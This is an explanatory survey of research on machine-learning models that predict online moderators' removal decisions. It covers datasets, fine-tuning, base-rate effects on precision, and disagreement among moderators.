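If removals alone don't show why a comment was removed, an obvious improvement is to train on the reasons as well. Park and colleagues did this in 2021 with NormVio, a dataset that combines moderators' actions with their comments. They searched the 100,000 most popular subreddits for moderators' replies to removed comments, kept the replies that quoted a rule or cited its number, and then recovered the removed comments from an archive. The dataset contains about 20,000 conversations that ended in a removal and 32,000 similar ones that did not.

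The researchers sorted the rules into nine types, such as spam, harassment and off-topic comments. *CPL-NoViD* (2023), by He, May and Lerman, reports that nearly half of the rules in the dataset's examples concern incivility. But the other types matter too. Perspective, the toxicity tool, missed 42% of all violations in Park and colleagues' test.

The researchers' own best model had a macro-F1 of 0.79 across the rule types. Adding the subreddit's name to the comment helped a lot, and one case suggests why. In r/classicwow, a community for an old version of the game World of Warcraft, somebody called another player a stupid idiot. A model that received only the comment classified it as harassment. The model that also received the subreddit's name classified it as incivility, which matched the civility rule the moderator had cited. The subreddit had no separate rule against harassment, so moderators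 used the civility rule for both. The reason a moderator gives therefore depends partly on which rules the subreddit has.

A model that predicts one of nine types can't point to a particular rule. *CPL-NoViD* instead puts the text of a rule and a comment into a sentence with a blank, which the model fills in to show whether the comment breaks the rule. ModQ, which Samory and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares a comment with all of a community's rules. One version, ModQ-Select, scores the comment against each rule and picks the best match. The other, ModQ-Extract, receives the rules as one passage and marks the relevant part. While training ModQ-Extract, the researchers shuffled the rules, renumbered them and left one out at random, so that the model couldn't rely on memorising that most removals in a community fall under Rule 2.

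They trained and tested ModQ on NormVio's Reddit data and on their own Lemmy data. These are some of the macro-F1 scores, with the older NormVio model for comparison:

| Type | NormVio model, Lemmy | ModQ-Select, Lemmy | NormVio model, Reddit | ModQ-Select, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incivility | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Harassment | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Publishing private details | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
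| Off-topic | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| No violation | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

ModQ-Select was usually better, but often by only a point or two. The scores also don't measure how often it chose the exact rule. To compare it with the older model, the researchers converted its choices into rule types, so picking a wrong rule of the right type still counted as correct.

On Lemmy, a simple classifier that counts words reached 0.80 for incivility, not far behind ModQ. On Reddit it scored 0.44, slightly worse than random guessing. The classifier had to learn each community separately, and the Reddit data had fewer than nine removals per community on average. ModQ could apply what it had learned in one community to another.

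Samory and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping 20 Lemmy communities out of training. All the models did worse on these than on familiar communities, but ModQ-Select still led in most categories. Both versions of ModQ also kept an advantage on 20 held-out rules, probably because ModQ receives the text of a new rule and can relate it to similar rules from elsewhere. A new community with no log could use such a model to flag possible violations, though ModQ-Select tends to miss some, especially incivility and breaches of rules about content or format.

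Training on reasons limits the data to removals that moderators explained. Samory and colleagues point out that moderators may explain only certain kinds of removal in public, which would skew the Reddit data. Their Lemmy data avoids that problem because the reasons come from the log, but it still leaves out removals without a reason. Neither dataset can show whether the stated reason was the real one. If Ana cites the kindness rule whenever gluten_tag annoys her, ModQ will learn to cite it too.

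### Why judging a comment differs from describing it

A community that distrusts its log could instead pay people to label comments. It might split a rule into simple questions, such as whether a comment contains an insult, and let a program remove any comment that gets a "yes". *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people answer differently when they describe something than when they judge whether it breaks a rule. The program may therefore remove comments that the same people would not say break the rule, even though this method seems more objective than relying on Ana.

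The researchers invented four codes, covering clothes, school meals, pets and forum comments. The forum code banned obscene language, threats, and negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion. They collected 2,000 real comments and recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. One group, who did not see the code, answered a question about each of these three features for each comment, and any "yes" counted as a violation. A separate group read the code and decided whether each comment violated it. Twenty people in each group labelled every comment.

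When people described features instead of judging violations, their answers implied more violations in all four settings, though logically the two methods should give the same results. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for forum comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. For 11 of the 12 features across the four codes, people were more likely to report the feature itself when they weren't judging a violation, so the gap didn't arise just because the people describing features had three chances to say "yes".

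A small difference between how many people call a comment unkind and how many say it breaks a rule can change its label. Suppose 11 of 20 people describe "Have you considered buying bread?" as unkind, but only 9 of another 20 would say it breaks the rule about kindness. By majority vote, the comment would be labeled "remove" by the first group and "approve" by the second.

The gap might have arisen because the first group didn't know what its answers were for. The researchers tested this by telling a third group that the aim was to find out whether a comment was respectful. The gap remained, and the share of comments with a statistically significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%.

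Balagopalan and colleagues think people may give the benefit of the doubt when they judge, because a wrong accusation could harm somebody. A little decision theory shows how this could work. Let p be how likely someone thinks it is that a comment is obscene, F the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of missing a violation. Finding a violation makes sense when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

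If a false accusation and a miss are equally bad, the threshold for finding a violation is 50%. If a false accusation is twice as bad, the threshold rises to 67%. Someone who is 60% sure that a comment is obscene would then describe it as obscene but not find a violation. The experiment didn't measure how bad people considered each error, so this interpretation is plausible but unconfirmed.

The difference carried over to the trained models. In all four settings, models trained on the descriptions wrongly flagged more items than models trained on direct judgements. For forum comments, switching a small model's training data from descriptions to judgements improved its accuracy by about 5.5%, while keeping the descriptions and using a larger model improved it by about 2.1%. These figures are rough because the results for comments varied a good deal. The gap might also be smaller on a forum's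 ordinary traffic, because the researchers selected comments that arguably had at least one of the banned features.

This is a good reason to prefer logged actions to descriptive labels such as toxicity ratings. When Ana removes a comment, she is judging whether to act against a member of her community, and her decision reflects how much benefit of the doubt she gives that member. If she gives gluten_tag less than she gives everyone else, the log reflects that too.

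## How closely do models trained on past decisions match moderators?

The small fine-tuned models that Zhan and colleagues tested agreed with moderators on about 91% of comments from r/changemyview, but on only 60% from r/AskReddit, where guessing would have scored 50%. Some communities' decisions are easier to predict than others'. Published scores also depend on how the researchers built the test, especially on where they got the acceptable comments and how many they included.

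### A Greek sports site

*Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos, 2017) used about 1.6 million comments from Gazzetta, a Greek sports news site. Two full-time moderators, with occasional help from journalists, had accepted about two-thirds of them and rejected the rest. The "keep" examples had therefore passed moderation, which makes them better than those in most Reddit data. The dataset also kept the real ratio of accepted to rejected comments.

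The main model was a recurrent neural network, which reads a comment one word at a time and updates a list of numbers representing what it has read so far. An attention mechanism gave more weight to the words that mattered most to the decision. The model then calculated a probability of rejection.

After training on 100,000 comments, the model had an AUC of 0.76, where guessing would score 0.50. Training on 1.45 million comments raised the model's AUC to 0.80. A list of suspicious words scored 0.62.

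The same kind of network reached 0.98 at recognising personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, where at least ten crowd workers had labelled each comment and the majority decided the label. A majority's view of one narrow offence is probably much easier to predict than a single moderator's decision about anything a football fan might write. A high score on a public dataset of insults is therefore weak evidence that a model can match moderators.

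Some of the errors on Gazzetta came from the labels. The moderators were sometimes told to be stricter, for example during violent events, and a comment's text doesn't show which instructions applied that day. Five people moderated 1,500 of the test comments again for the study. The share of rejections fell from 29% to 22%, and the model's AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.85 without any further training.

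Pavlopoulos and colleagues also had their system reject comments scored above one threshold, accept those below another and leave the rest to a moderator. Moderators were baffled when asked to choose the thresholds, but they could easily say what share of comments they had time to check. The researchers therefore started from that share and searched for the thresholds that made the automatic decisions most accurate. They gave extra weight to correct acceptances, because moderators worried more about letting abuse through than about rejecting something harmless.

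When people checked half of the comments, at least 85% of the system's automatic rejections and at least 85% of its automatic acceptances were correct. When the system decided everything itself, as few as 56% of its rejections were correct. On the comments that the five people had moderated again, the share of correct rejections fell from 88% to 48%.

### Crossmod

Few subreddits have a million decisions to learn from. To get around this, Chandrasekharan, Gandhi and colleagues (2019), in *Crossmod*, pooled decisions from many communities. They interviewed 11 moderators from 10 subreddits about their existing tools, then built a system that combines many classifiers. The system learned from 100 subreddits, according to Tessa, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*. The idea is that if moderators in most communities would remove a remark,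 it is probably unwelcome in another community too.

The researchers tested Crossmod in a controlled simulation of live conversations from two subreddits, each with over 10 million subscribers. Four moderators reviewed comments drawn at random from existing threads. Crossmod's accuracy against their judgements was 86%, and its recall was over 87.5%. The "keep" examples in this test were comments that a moderator had reviewed and would have left up.

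The moderators said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments that Crossmod flagged, but 98.3% of them were still online. Crossmod's precision on these comments would have been about 2% instead of 95% if it had been measured against Reddit's actual removals.

The moderators of those subreddits may have overlooked nearly all of these comments. Moderators may also be stricter when a researcher shows them a comment than when they are working through a queue.

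Eshwar Chandrasekharan, who built Crossmod, later said in a University of Illinois talk announcement that a subreddit with over 14 million members was using it. But the moderators' 95.3% comes from the controlled test, and what four people say they would remove may differ from what a whole team removes in practice.

### Fine-tuning on approvals and removals

Newer systems usually fine-tune a language model. In a typical example, Zhan and colleagues wrote each decision as a prompt that asked whether the comment was undesirable. The right answer was "True" if moderators had removed the comment and "False" otherwise.

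A language model answers by giving a score to every word it could produce next. Let z be the score for "True" minus the score for "False". If we ignore all other words, the probability of removal is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The training program compares p with the label y, which is 1 for a removal and 0 for a comment that stayed up. The measure of error is called the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

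If p is the model's probability of removal, the loss is −ln p for a removed comment, as in Ana's bread example, and −ln(1 − p) for a comment that stayed up. If Ana approved a comment about weighing flour and the model gives it a 0.60 probability of removal, the loss is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. If the model gives it 0.99, the loss is 4.61. A confident prediction that doesn't match the label therefore has a high loss, even when the prediction is right and the label is wrong because Ana never saw the comment.

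To reduce the loss, the program calculates the slope of L with respect to z, which is p − y. For the flour comment at 0.60, the slope is 0.60, so the program lowers z. For a removed comment that already has a probability of 0.95, the slope is only −0.05, so the program barely changes anything. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how much each parameter contributed and adjusts the parameters slightly.

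Adjusting all of a model's billions of parameters takes expensive hardware. Zhan and colleagues used a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each large table of parameters W and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here r, which Zhan and colleagues set to 16, is the width of the thin tables, and α controls the size of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain about 131,000. Training changes only B and A. The researchers trained on each subreddit's 8,000 comments once, using a server with a single graphics processor.

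### Choosing a removal threshold

The trained model produces a probability, and the community has to choose the threshold at which a comment is removed. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation, the formula from the previous section gives a threshold of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

That works only if the probabilities are realistic. A model trained on equal numbers of removed comments and other comments will overestimate how often ordinary comments deserve removal. Suppose 5% of the comments in Ana's subreddit deserve removal, and the model gives a sarcastic reply a score of 0.85, or odds of 5.7 to 1. Dividing those odds by 19, as with the comments that mentioned a "mod", gives odds of 0.3 to 1, or a probability of about 23%. To be 80% sure, Ana would need a score of about 0.987.

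This correction assumes that the scores were accurate on the balanced data, which may not be true. It is safer to run the model on a realistic sample that moderators have reviewed, sort the comments by score and see how precision changes as the threshold rises.

Reddit's own harassment filter used a language model trained on "moderator actions" and on content that Reddit's tools and staff had removed. It gave moderators a simpler choice. The low setting filtered the least content but was the most accurate, while the high setting filtered more but made more mistakes, according to Slashdot's *Reddit will now use an AI model to fight harassment* (2024). The filter tagged content as "potential harassment" in the moderation queue so that moderators could check its decisions.

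### Small trained models against large untrained ones

Zhan and colleagues used 150,000 comments from 15 subreddits to compare small fine-tuned models with larger ones that received only a prompt. The comments came from a dataset of 2016 and 2017 removals that Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues collected for *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018). The "keep" examples were comments that moderators hadn't removed, which is a common shortcut. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), for example, describes an earlier test of untrained models on 95 subreddits that got its "not removed" comments by querying Reddit. The scores therefore measure how well a model separates removed comments from everything else. Samory's classifiers did much worse when they had to separate removed comments from ones that moderators had approved.

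These are the average results across the 15 subreddits:

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo | Fine-tuned | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fine-tuned | 77% | 77% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned | 73% | 73% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt only | 66% | 76% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompt only | 66% | 77% | 43% |
| Command R+ | Prompt only | 61% | 86% | 23% |

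The training made the difference. Before it, Llama and Gemma were close to guessing, and Mistral's average accuracy was 61%.

The advantage was largest in communities with unusual standards. On r/askscience, where people expect scientific answers, GPT-4o caught 13% of the removals and the fine-tuned Mistral model caught 76%. On r/movies, GPT-4o's accuracy was 80% and the Mistral model's was 83%. GPT-4o could presumably recognise ordinary rudeness about films, but it had no information about how strict the moderators of r/askscience were.

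The fine-tuned models removed too many short comments. For example, someone on r/changemyview replied "Very succinctly stated" to a comment of more than 300 words. The moderators and all three large models left the joke up, but a fine-tuned model removed it. The fine-tuned models also missed many comments about wars, political controversies and gender that moderators had removed and the large models caught.

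Another disadvantage of relying on a company's model is that the company can change it. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, recall fell from 56% to 45%, while precision rose from 74% to 76%. The newer version misclassified 2,166 comments that the older one had classified correctly. A subreddit using it would have become more lenient without its moderators choosing to.

### Why balanced tests mislead

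Half of the comments in these tests had been removed, whereas most comments on a real subreddit are fine. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, estimated that 6.25% of comments in 97 popular subreddits were antisocial in 2016, and 4.28% in 2020.

Suppose a model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable comments. In a balanced test of 1,000 comments, it flags 450 of the 500 violations and 50 of the 500 acceptable comments. Of the 500 comments it flags, 450 are violations, so its precision is 90%.

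If only 2% of the comments break the rules, the model flags 18 of the 20 violations, but it also flags 98 of the 980 acceptable comments. Its precision is 18/116, or about 15.5%. The model's error rates on violations and on acceptable comments are the same as before, but more than five out of six removals are now mistakes.

In general, if a share b of comments break the rules, the model's recall is R and it wrongly flags a share f of acceptable comments, then

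precision = R × b / (R × b + f × (1 − b))

For the same model and 10,000 comments, this gives:

| Share that break the rules | Correct removals | Wrong removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 2% | 180 | 980 | 15.5% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |

To keep 90% precision when 2% of comments break the rules, the model could wrongly flag only about one acceptable comment in 490.

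The same formula roughly estimates how the models in Zhan and colleagues' test would do on ordinary traffic. Mistral's average results imply that it wrongly flagged about 22% of the comments that had stayed up. If moderators removed 5% of comments, its precision would fall from 78% to about 15%. Even on r/changemyview, its best subreddit, precision would fall from 90% to about 32%. Crossmod's results suggest that moderators would agree with some of the flags counted as wrong if they saw the comments, so the true precision may be higher.

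Zhan and colleagues tested models on r/changemyview and r/AskReddit with 1%, 5% and 10% of comments removed, but they reported AUC. Mistral scored between 0.78 and 0.79 at all three levels, and GPT-4o between 0.68 and 0.70. These stable scores aren't reassuring, because AUC compares removed comments with other comments one pair at a time, so adding more acceptable comments hardly changes it, even if the model would remove many of them.

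A large test from October 2026 shows the effect with real comments. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), researchers had Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, label 1.25 million comments on news articles. It flagged 65.1% of the comments that human raters considered toxic and 18.8% of the others. It flagged 22.3% of all comments, which implies that about 7.6% were toxic and that only about 22% of its flags were correct. On a balanced test, the same model would have had a precision of 78%. (The labels came from crowd workers, so this measures agreement with them and not with moderators.)

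### Serving communities that have no log

A new subreddit has no past decisions to train on, but Zhan and colleagues found that models trained on one community could often be useful in another. On r/AskReddit, Mistral models trained on seven other subreddits beat the one trained on r/AskReddit, perhaps because that subreddit's removals followed so little pattern.

In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one model, or "expert", for each of seven subreddits, and five more for types of violation such as incivility and spam. When a comment comes from an unfamiliar community, their system selects the most relevant experts, for example by comparing the comment with those in each expert's training data. The selected experts vote to remove or keep the comment, and the system either takes a majority vote or weights each vote by the expert's relevance. GPT-4o then writes the moderators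 a short explanation of how the experts voted.

The researchers tested the system on 30 subreddits it hadn't trained on, using the same collection of removals from 2016 and 2017. The "keep" examples were again comments that moderators hadn't removed. The best version with community experts had an F1 of 0.72, and the best with violation experts had 0.67. A single model fine-tuned on all seven subreddits scored 0.66, and GPT-4o scored 0.52 with only a prompt.

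These numbers make the system look better than it is. The violation experts scored only 0.67, the same as a program would get on a balanced test by removing everything. The Llama-based experts had a precision of about 53%, barely better than removing comments at random.

The community experts did better on F1. The Llama version had a precision of 63% and a recall of 73%, compared with 82% and 38% for GPT-4o, but on a balanced test this means an accuracy of about 65% for both. GPT-4o's F1 was much lower because it removed far fewer comments, and F1 doesn't count acceptable comments correctly left up.

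Goyal and colleagues also tried a more realistic mix, in which 5% of comments had been removed. On r/Overwatch, a video game community where the system worked best, its AUC was 0.90 but its macro-F1 was only 0.49, no better than removing nothing. The system ranked comments well, but its threshold was far too low for a community where most comments are fine. It might be useful for sorting a queue or, with a much higher threshold, for removing comments.

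The researchers checked 120 of the explanations and found that all of them accurately described how the experts had voted. This doesn't show that the votes were right or that the explanations would help a moderator notice a wrong vote.

### What newer models add

Newer models have surpassed all those that Zhan and colleagues compared. MoMoE used two of the same small models, and the systems from 2017 and 2019 are older still. All these systems' scores are evidence that moderators' decisions contain patterns a model can learn, but they are a poor guide to how accurate a model would be now.

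By September 2026, researchers were testing Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemma 4. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that these models mostly agreed with each other, but that doesn't show that they agree with a community's moderators. The researchers checked disputed labels against human annotators.

*Case as Judge* (2026), from November, reports much higher scores for a system that retrieves similar past cases instead of training on them. On comments from three subreddits, its precision was 87–90% and its recall was 90–92%. The labels came from a dataset built to study user behavior before and after moderation interventions, so they may not match what the subreddits' own moderators would have decided. Also, if half of the test comments were violations, these scores would be close to those of the imaginary model above, whose precision fell to 15.5%.

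The choice of "keep" examples matters for new models too. The Reddit test that Mazzoni and Failla used in October 2026 pairs each violation with another comment from the same discussion, so a model can't do well just by learning that some topics, such as politics, attract more removals. Jev's accuracy with past cases was 65.1%, and it also had to name the right rule. These differences make its result hard to compare with the 78% for Mistral.

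None of these three tests used a model trained on moderators' decisions. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) comes closer, with a model trained on 501,540 decisions by survey respondents about whether to remove a comment. The model had an AUC of 0.74 when it received only the comment's text, and 0.84 when it also received information about the respondent. The researchers think 0.84 is close to the limit that human disagreement allows. The respondents weren't moderators, but disagreement creates the same difficulty in a moderation team's log. If Ana removes a joke that a colleague would approve, no model can predict both decisions from the joke alone.

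## How often do moderators disagree, and what does that do to the labels?

*The Gray Area* has the largest body of evidence on moderators overruling each other, with 4.3 million approvals and removals. It reports that 13.54% of these actions, or 578,251, belong to disputed cases. A case is one comment and all the actions taken on it. It is disputed if at least two moderators acted and the actions include both an approval and a removal. Bots such as AutoModerator count as moderators.

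The researchers divided the cases into four groups. In Ana's subreddit, where she has a colleague called Ben, they might look like this:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | Ana removes a comment and nobody changes that |
| Undisputed, with a bot | AutoModerator removes a link and nobody changes that |
| Disputed, humans only | Ana removes a joke and Ben approves it |
| Disputed, with a bot | AutoModerator removes a question and Ana approves it |

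A case can go undisputed even if the moderators don't agree on it. Ben may think Ana was wrong to remove a comment but say nothing, or he may never have seen the comment.

### Counting actions and counting cases

*The Gray Area* reports that 13.54% of moderator actions were in disputed cases, but summarises this as one in seven cases. Every disputed case has at least two actions, so at most about 289,000 cases were disputed. The log covers about 3.7 million comments, so no more than about 8% of cases, or one in thirteen, were disputed.

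The figures on who was involved are harder to reconcile. According to the paper, 53.86% of the disputed actions come from cases that involved only humans. It also sorts the disputed cases by who acted first and who acted last:

| First | Last | Share of disputed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bot | Human | 87.00% |
| Human | Human | 7.79% |
| Bot | Bot | 4.47% |
| Human | Bot | 0.73% |

A case that involves only humans must begin and end with a human, so at most 7.79% of disputed cases can involve only humans. For these cases to contain 53.86% of the actions, they would need, on average, about 14 times as many actions as the other cases. Since a disputed case has at least two actions, that means at least 28 or so per case, which seems unlikely for a dispute between two moderators.

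The 53.86% is more likely to be the share of disputed actions that humans took. If every disputed case had exactly two actions, the table would imply a human share of 51.7%, and some cases with more than two actions could easily account for the difference. On this reading, at least 92% of disputed cases involved a bot, whereas the paper's abstract reports almost half.

In 93.46% of the cases that went from a bot to a human, the bot removed the comment and a human then approved it. These reversals make up about 81% of all disputed cases. They are evidence of how often filters make mistakes, but provide little evidence about whether Ana and Ben agree.

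Disputes between humans account for at most about 22,500 cases, or 0.6% of the comments in the log. Some of these may not be disagreements about individual comments, because the count apparently includes whole-thread reviews. If Ben removes a thread and Ana restores it, every comment in it counts as a disputed case.

### Disagreements that never reach the log

Moderators rarely have time to check each other's work, so a dispute rate of 0.6% doesn't show that they usually agree. A better way to measure disagreement is to have two moderators judge the same comment separately.

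Koshy et al. (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, studied four of that subreddit's 19 moderators. They had two of them judge each of 134 past comments, which in most cases those two had not dealt with before. The two disagreed about 14% of the time (the paper also gives 16%). Pairs of ordinary users disagreed on 28% of the same comments, so the moderators shared a standard to some extent.

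The moderators disagreed with the subreddit's original decisions 26% of the time, more often than they disagreed with each other. Suppose the team has a consensus on each comment, and every judgement departs from it independently. Two survey answers disagree 14% of the time, so each answer would depart from the consensus about 7.6% of the time. The original decisions would have to depart from it about 22% of the time to differ from the survey answers 26% of the time.

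This would make the log a considerably worse guide to the team's views than a moderator's answers to a questionnaire. But Koshy et al. chose many of the comments based on what had happened to them. For each rule, for example, they included some comments that readers had reported and moderators had left up. The sample may therefore contain more of the log's mistakes than usual. The study was also a small pilot in one subreddit.

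*Venire* mentions only one other direct test, in which Lucas and colleagues found in 2019 that moderators of another large subreddit disagreed on 23% of 222 comments. Both rates are far above 0.6%. Different communities and methods may explain part of the gap, but most of it is probably because a second moderator seldom reviews the same comment.

### The subjects moderators dispute most

In *The Gray Area*, almost 10% of disputed cases with a stated reason concerned trolling, compared with 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment, doxxing and brigading were also more common among disputed cases. Doxxing is publishing someone's private details, and brigading is when users of one subreddit descend on another to disrupt or manipulate its discussions. Suicide accounted for 1.5% of disputed cases and almost none of the undisputed ones.

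Many of these decisions depend on what the writer meant. "Have you considered buying bread?" might be trolling or a sincere suggestion, and Ana and Ben could read it differently without either being careless. Spam, links and formatting caused fewer disputes because questions such as whether a title is too long leave little room for disagreement.

These figures are consistent with most trolling cases being undisputed. If moderators disputed 8% of all cases, and trolling made up 10% of disputed cases and 5% of the rest, then they disputed about 15% of trolling cases. The rates also varied between communities. For rules about content, the share of disputed cases reached 61% in gaming subreddits such as r/KotakuInAction, where the researchers suspect poor keyword filters.

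Most comments had no stated reason, so the researchers also grouped the disputed comments by their wording. One large theme was complaints about moderators, rules and Reddit. Another was users telling each other to behave, as in "Y'all's can't behave". Many other comments were low-effort remarks, such as "Keanu moment", which some moderators will consider harmless and others a waste of space.

### How much does the text reveal about the decision?

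If moderators disagree because a comment is ambiguous, its text should be a poor guide to the final decision. The researchers tested this with pointwise V-information, or PVI, where V stands for the family of models that makes the predictions. For a comment x with final decision y,

PVI = log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability a trained model assigns to the actual decision given the comment, and p(y) is the share of training cases that ended in that decision. That share is the best estimate available without the comment.

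Suppose half of the training cases ended in removal, so log₂ p(y) is −1. If Ana removed the remark about buying bread and the model gave removal a probability of 0.8, the PVI is −0.32 + 1, or 0.68. If the model gave it 0.5, the PVI is 0, because reading the comment didn't help. At 0.1 the PVI is −2.32, because reading the comment made the model's prediction worse.

Human moderators disagreed about one comment in the data before it was removed. It began "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" and mentioned buying during downtime at work. Its PVI was −2.41, which means the model had given removal a probability of only about 9%, and that seems reasonable given what the comment said.

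The researchers calculated PVI on a sample of 24,000 cases, 1,000 from each subreddit. The sample had equal numbers of disputed and undisputed cases, and equal numbers of approvals and removals. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on four-fifths of the cases and scored the remaining fifth. They repeated this until every case had a score from a model that hadn't trained on it.

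Disputes among humans had lower PVI than undisputed human decisions across almost the whole range of scores, meaning they were harder. Undisputed decisions involving bots also had lower PVI than undisputed human decisions. Disputes involving bots, a much larger group in which a human usually corrected a bot, had higher PVI and so were easier. *The Gray Area* concludes that disputed cases are inherently harder to decide, but by its own measure this is true only of disputes among humans.

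"Inherently" is also too strong. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), which introduced PVI, measures difficulty relative to a given model family and dataset. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that changing the form of an input can make its information easier for a model to use. RoBERTa read only the comment, so a low score may mean that the missing thread mattered, or that a better model would have understood the joke.

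### Six models on disputed cases

The researchers then gave the same cases to six language models, along with each subreddit's rules. These are the macro-F1 scores for predicting the final decision:

| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Undisputed, with a bot | Disputed, humans only | Disputed, with a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
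| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

Llama 70B did best overall, but its score fell from 0.61 on undisputed human decisions to 0.51 on disputes among humans. Random guessing would score about 0.50 on a balanced test. Even 0.61 is a poor result. Llama 70B has nearly nine times as many parameters as Llama 8B but scored only 0.01 higher on the undisputed human decisions.

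Part of the drop in performance on disputes may come from how the researchers built the sample. They balanced approvals and removals across all disputed cases, not within each group. Disputes with a bot usually end in approval, so disputes among humans probably supplied a large share of the removals. If nine in ten cases in a group ended in removal, a coin toss would have a macro-F1 of only 0.40, and a model that rarely predicted removal would do badly however clear the cases were. The PVI comparison has a similar weakness if removals are generally harder to recognise than approvals.

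The published abstract calls work on improving these models "unpromising", but the experiment only weakly supports that claim. The models worked from prompts, without training on any subreddit's past decisions, and much stronger ones now exist. A newer model might do better, particularly if it also received the thread, but its input still wouldn't show that Ben happened to look last.

### Does the last moderator know best?

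Every score in that table depends on treating the last action as the right answer. *The Gray Area* justifies this by saying that the last action is the decision that persisted. That is reasonable for predicting whether a comment will stay up, but it doesn't show that the decision was correct.

The best argument for trusting the last moderator is that moderators who reverse a colleague tend to be more experienced. The researchers found 11,587 pairs of conflicting actions by two human moderators whose seniority they could compare. On average, the moderator who reversed a colleague had joined the team 51 days before them (95% confidence interval 37 to 65 days). The paper describes this as a hierarchy of competence, in which experts correct less experienced colleagues.

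Fifty-one days is a small difference, given that the moderators' joining dates spanned more than 13 years. If every pair had joined exactly 500 days apart, an average of 51 days would mean that the senior moderator made only 55% of the reversals. Newer moderators may therefore have overruled more senior ones in a large minority of cases. The researchers also had joining dates for only about 60% of the human moderators.

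Senior moderators may also have more power without having better judgement. Reddit generally lets moderators remove colleagues who joined the team after them, so a newcomer might let a senior moderator's reversal stand without agreeing with it. The newcomer may also not notice the reversal. In either case, the senior moderator's decision becomes the label.

Suppose each comment is labeled with the last action taken on it. If AutoModerator removes a comment, Ana approves it and Ben removes it again, the label is "remove", although the two humans are split. If Ana then restores the comment, the label becomes "approve", even though there is no new information about the comment. Three approvals followed by one removal also produce the label "remove", which doesn't show how one-sided the disagreement was.

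Sometimes the last moderator has better information, for example because the author has since apologised or a harmless thread has turned into a fight. In that case the two moderators judged different situations, and the first decision may have been right when Ana made it. A model that receives only the comment can't learn why the decision changed.

The researchers also modelled how often Llama 70B matched individual human moderators on disputed cases. Increasing the moderator's experience by two standard deviations raised the match rate from a baseline of about 53% to about 56%. An equally large increase in PVI raised it from the same baseline to about 65%. This is slight evidence that experienced moderators are more predictable, but the model's match rate is too close to chance to show which moderator was right.

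A fairer test would show disputed comments to other members of the team without revealing who made each decision or in what order. If they agreed with the last action much more than half the time, the convention would have some support. *The Gray Area* doesn't include such a test. For now, the convention seems sensible when a human corrects an obvious filter mistake and doubtful when two humans disagree.

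*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared professional moderators at an American publisher with 863 registered users. The users would have published about two-thirds of the uncivil comments they judged. Barnoy argues against treating the professionals as a neutral standard, because their decisions also reflect their employer's policies and the risks it wants to avoid.

### The limit that disagreement sets

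Suppose Ana and Ben each judge the same 1,000 reported comments and agree on 800. On each of the other 200, one moderator would approve the comment and the other would remove it, so any prediction matches exactly one of them. A model can therefore match both moderators on at most 80% of these comments.

| What the model does | Matches Ana | Matches Ben | Matches both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies Ana perfectly | 100% | 80% | 80% |
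| Copies Ben perfectly | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Sides with each on half of the disagreements | 90% | 90% | 80% |

More generally, let g be the share of comments on which the two agree, and let a and b be the model's accuracy against each of them. A comment they agree on can add a match with both, while a comment they disagree on always adds one match. Therefore

a + b ≤ 2g + (1 − g) = 1 + g

With g at 0.8, the two accuracies can add up to at most 180%, so a model that matches Ana 95% of the time can match Ben at most 85% of the time. Once the model matches Ana more than 80% of the time, any further improvement on Ana's labels lowers its maximum possible accuracy on Ben's. That improvement means the model fits Ana better, which the community may or may not want.

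Better technology can get closer to this limit but can't remove it. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether Bluesky posts were rude. The human labels came from three sources, Bluesky's moderation service and two of the researchers, and any two of them agreed on 83–92% of posts. The models' accuracy was in the same range, at 84–91%. On posts where all three human labels matched, the models caught 95–98% of the rude ones and correctly cleared 91–96% of the others. At least some of the models' apparent errors were therefore on posts that people also disagreed about.

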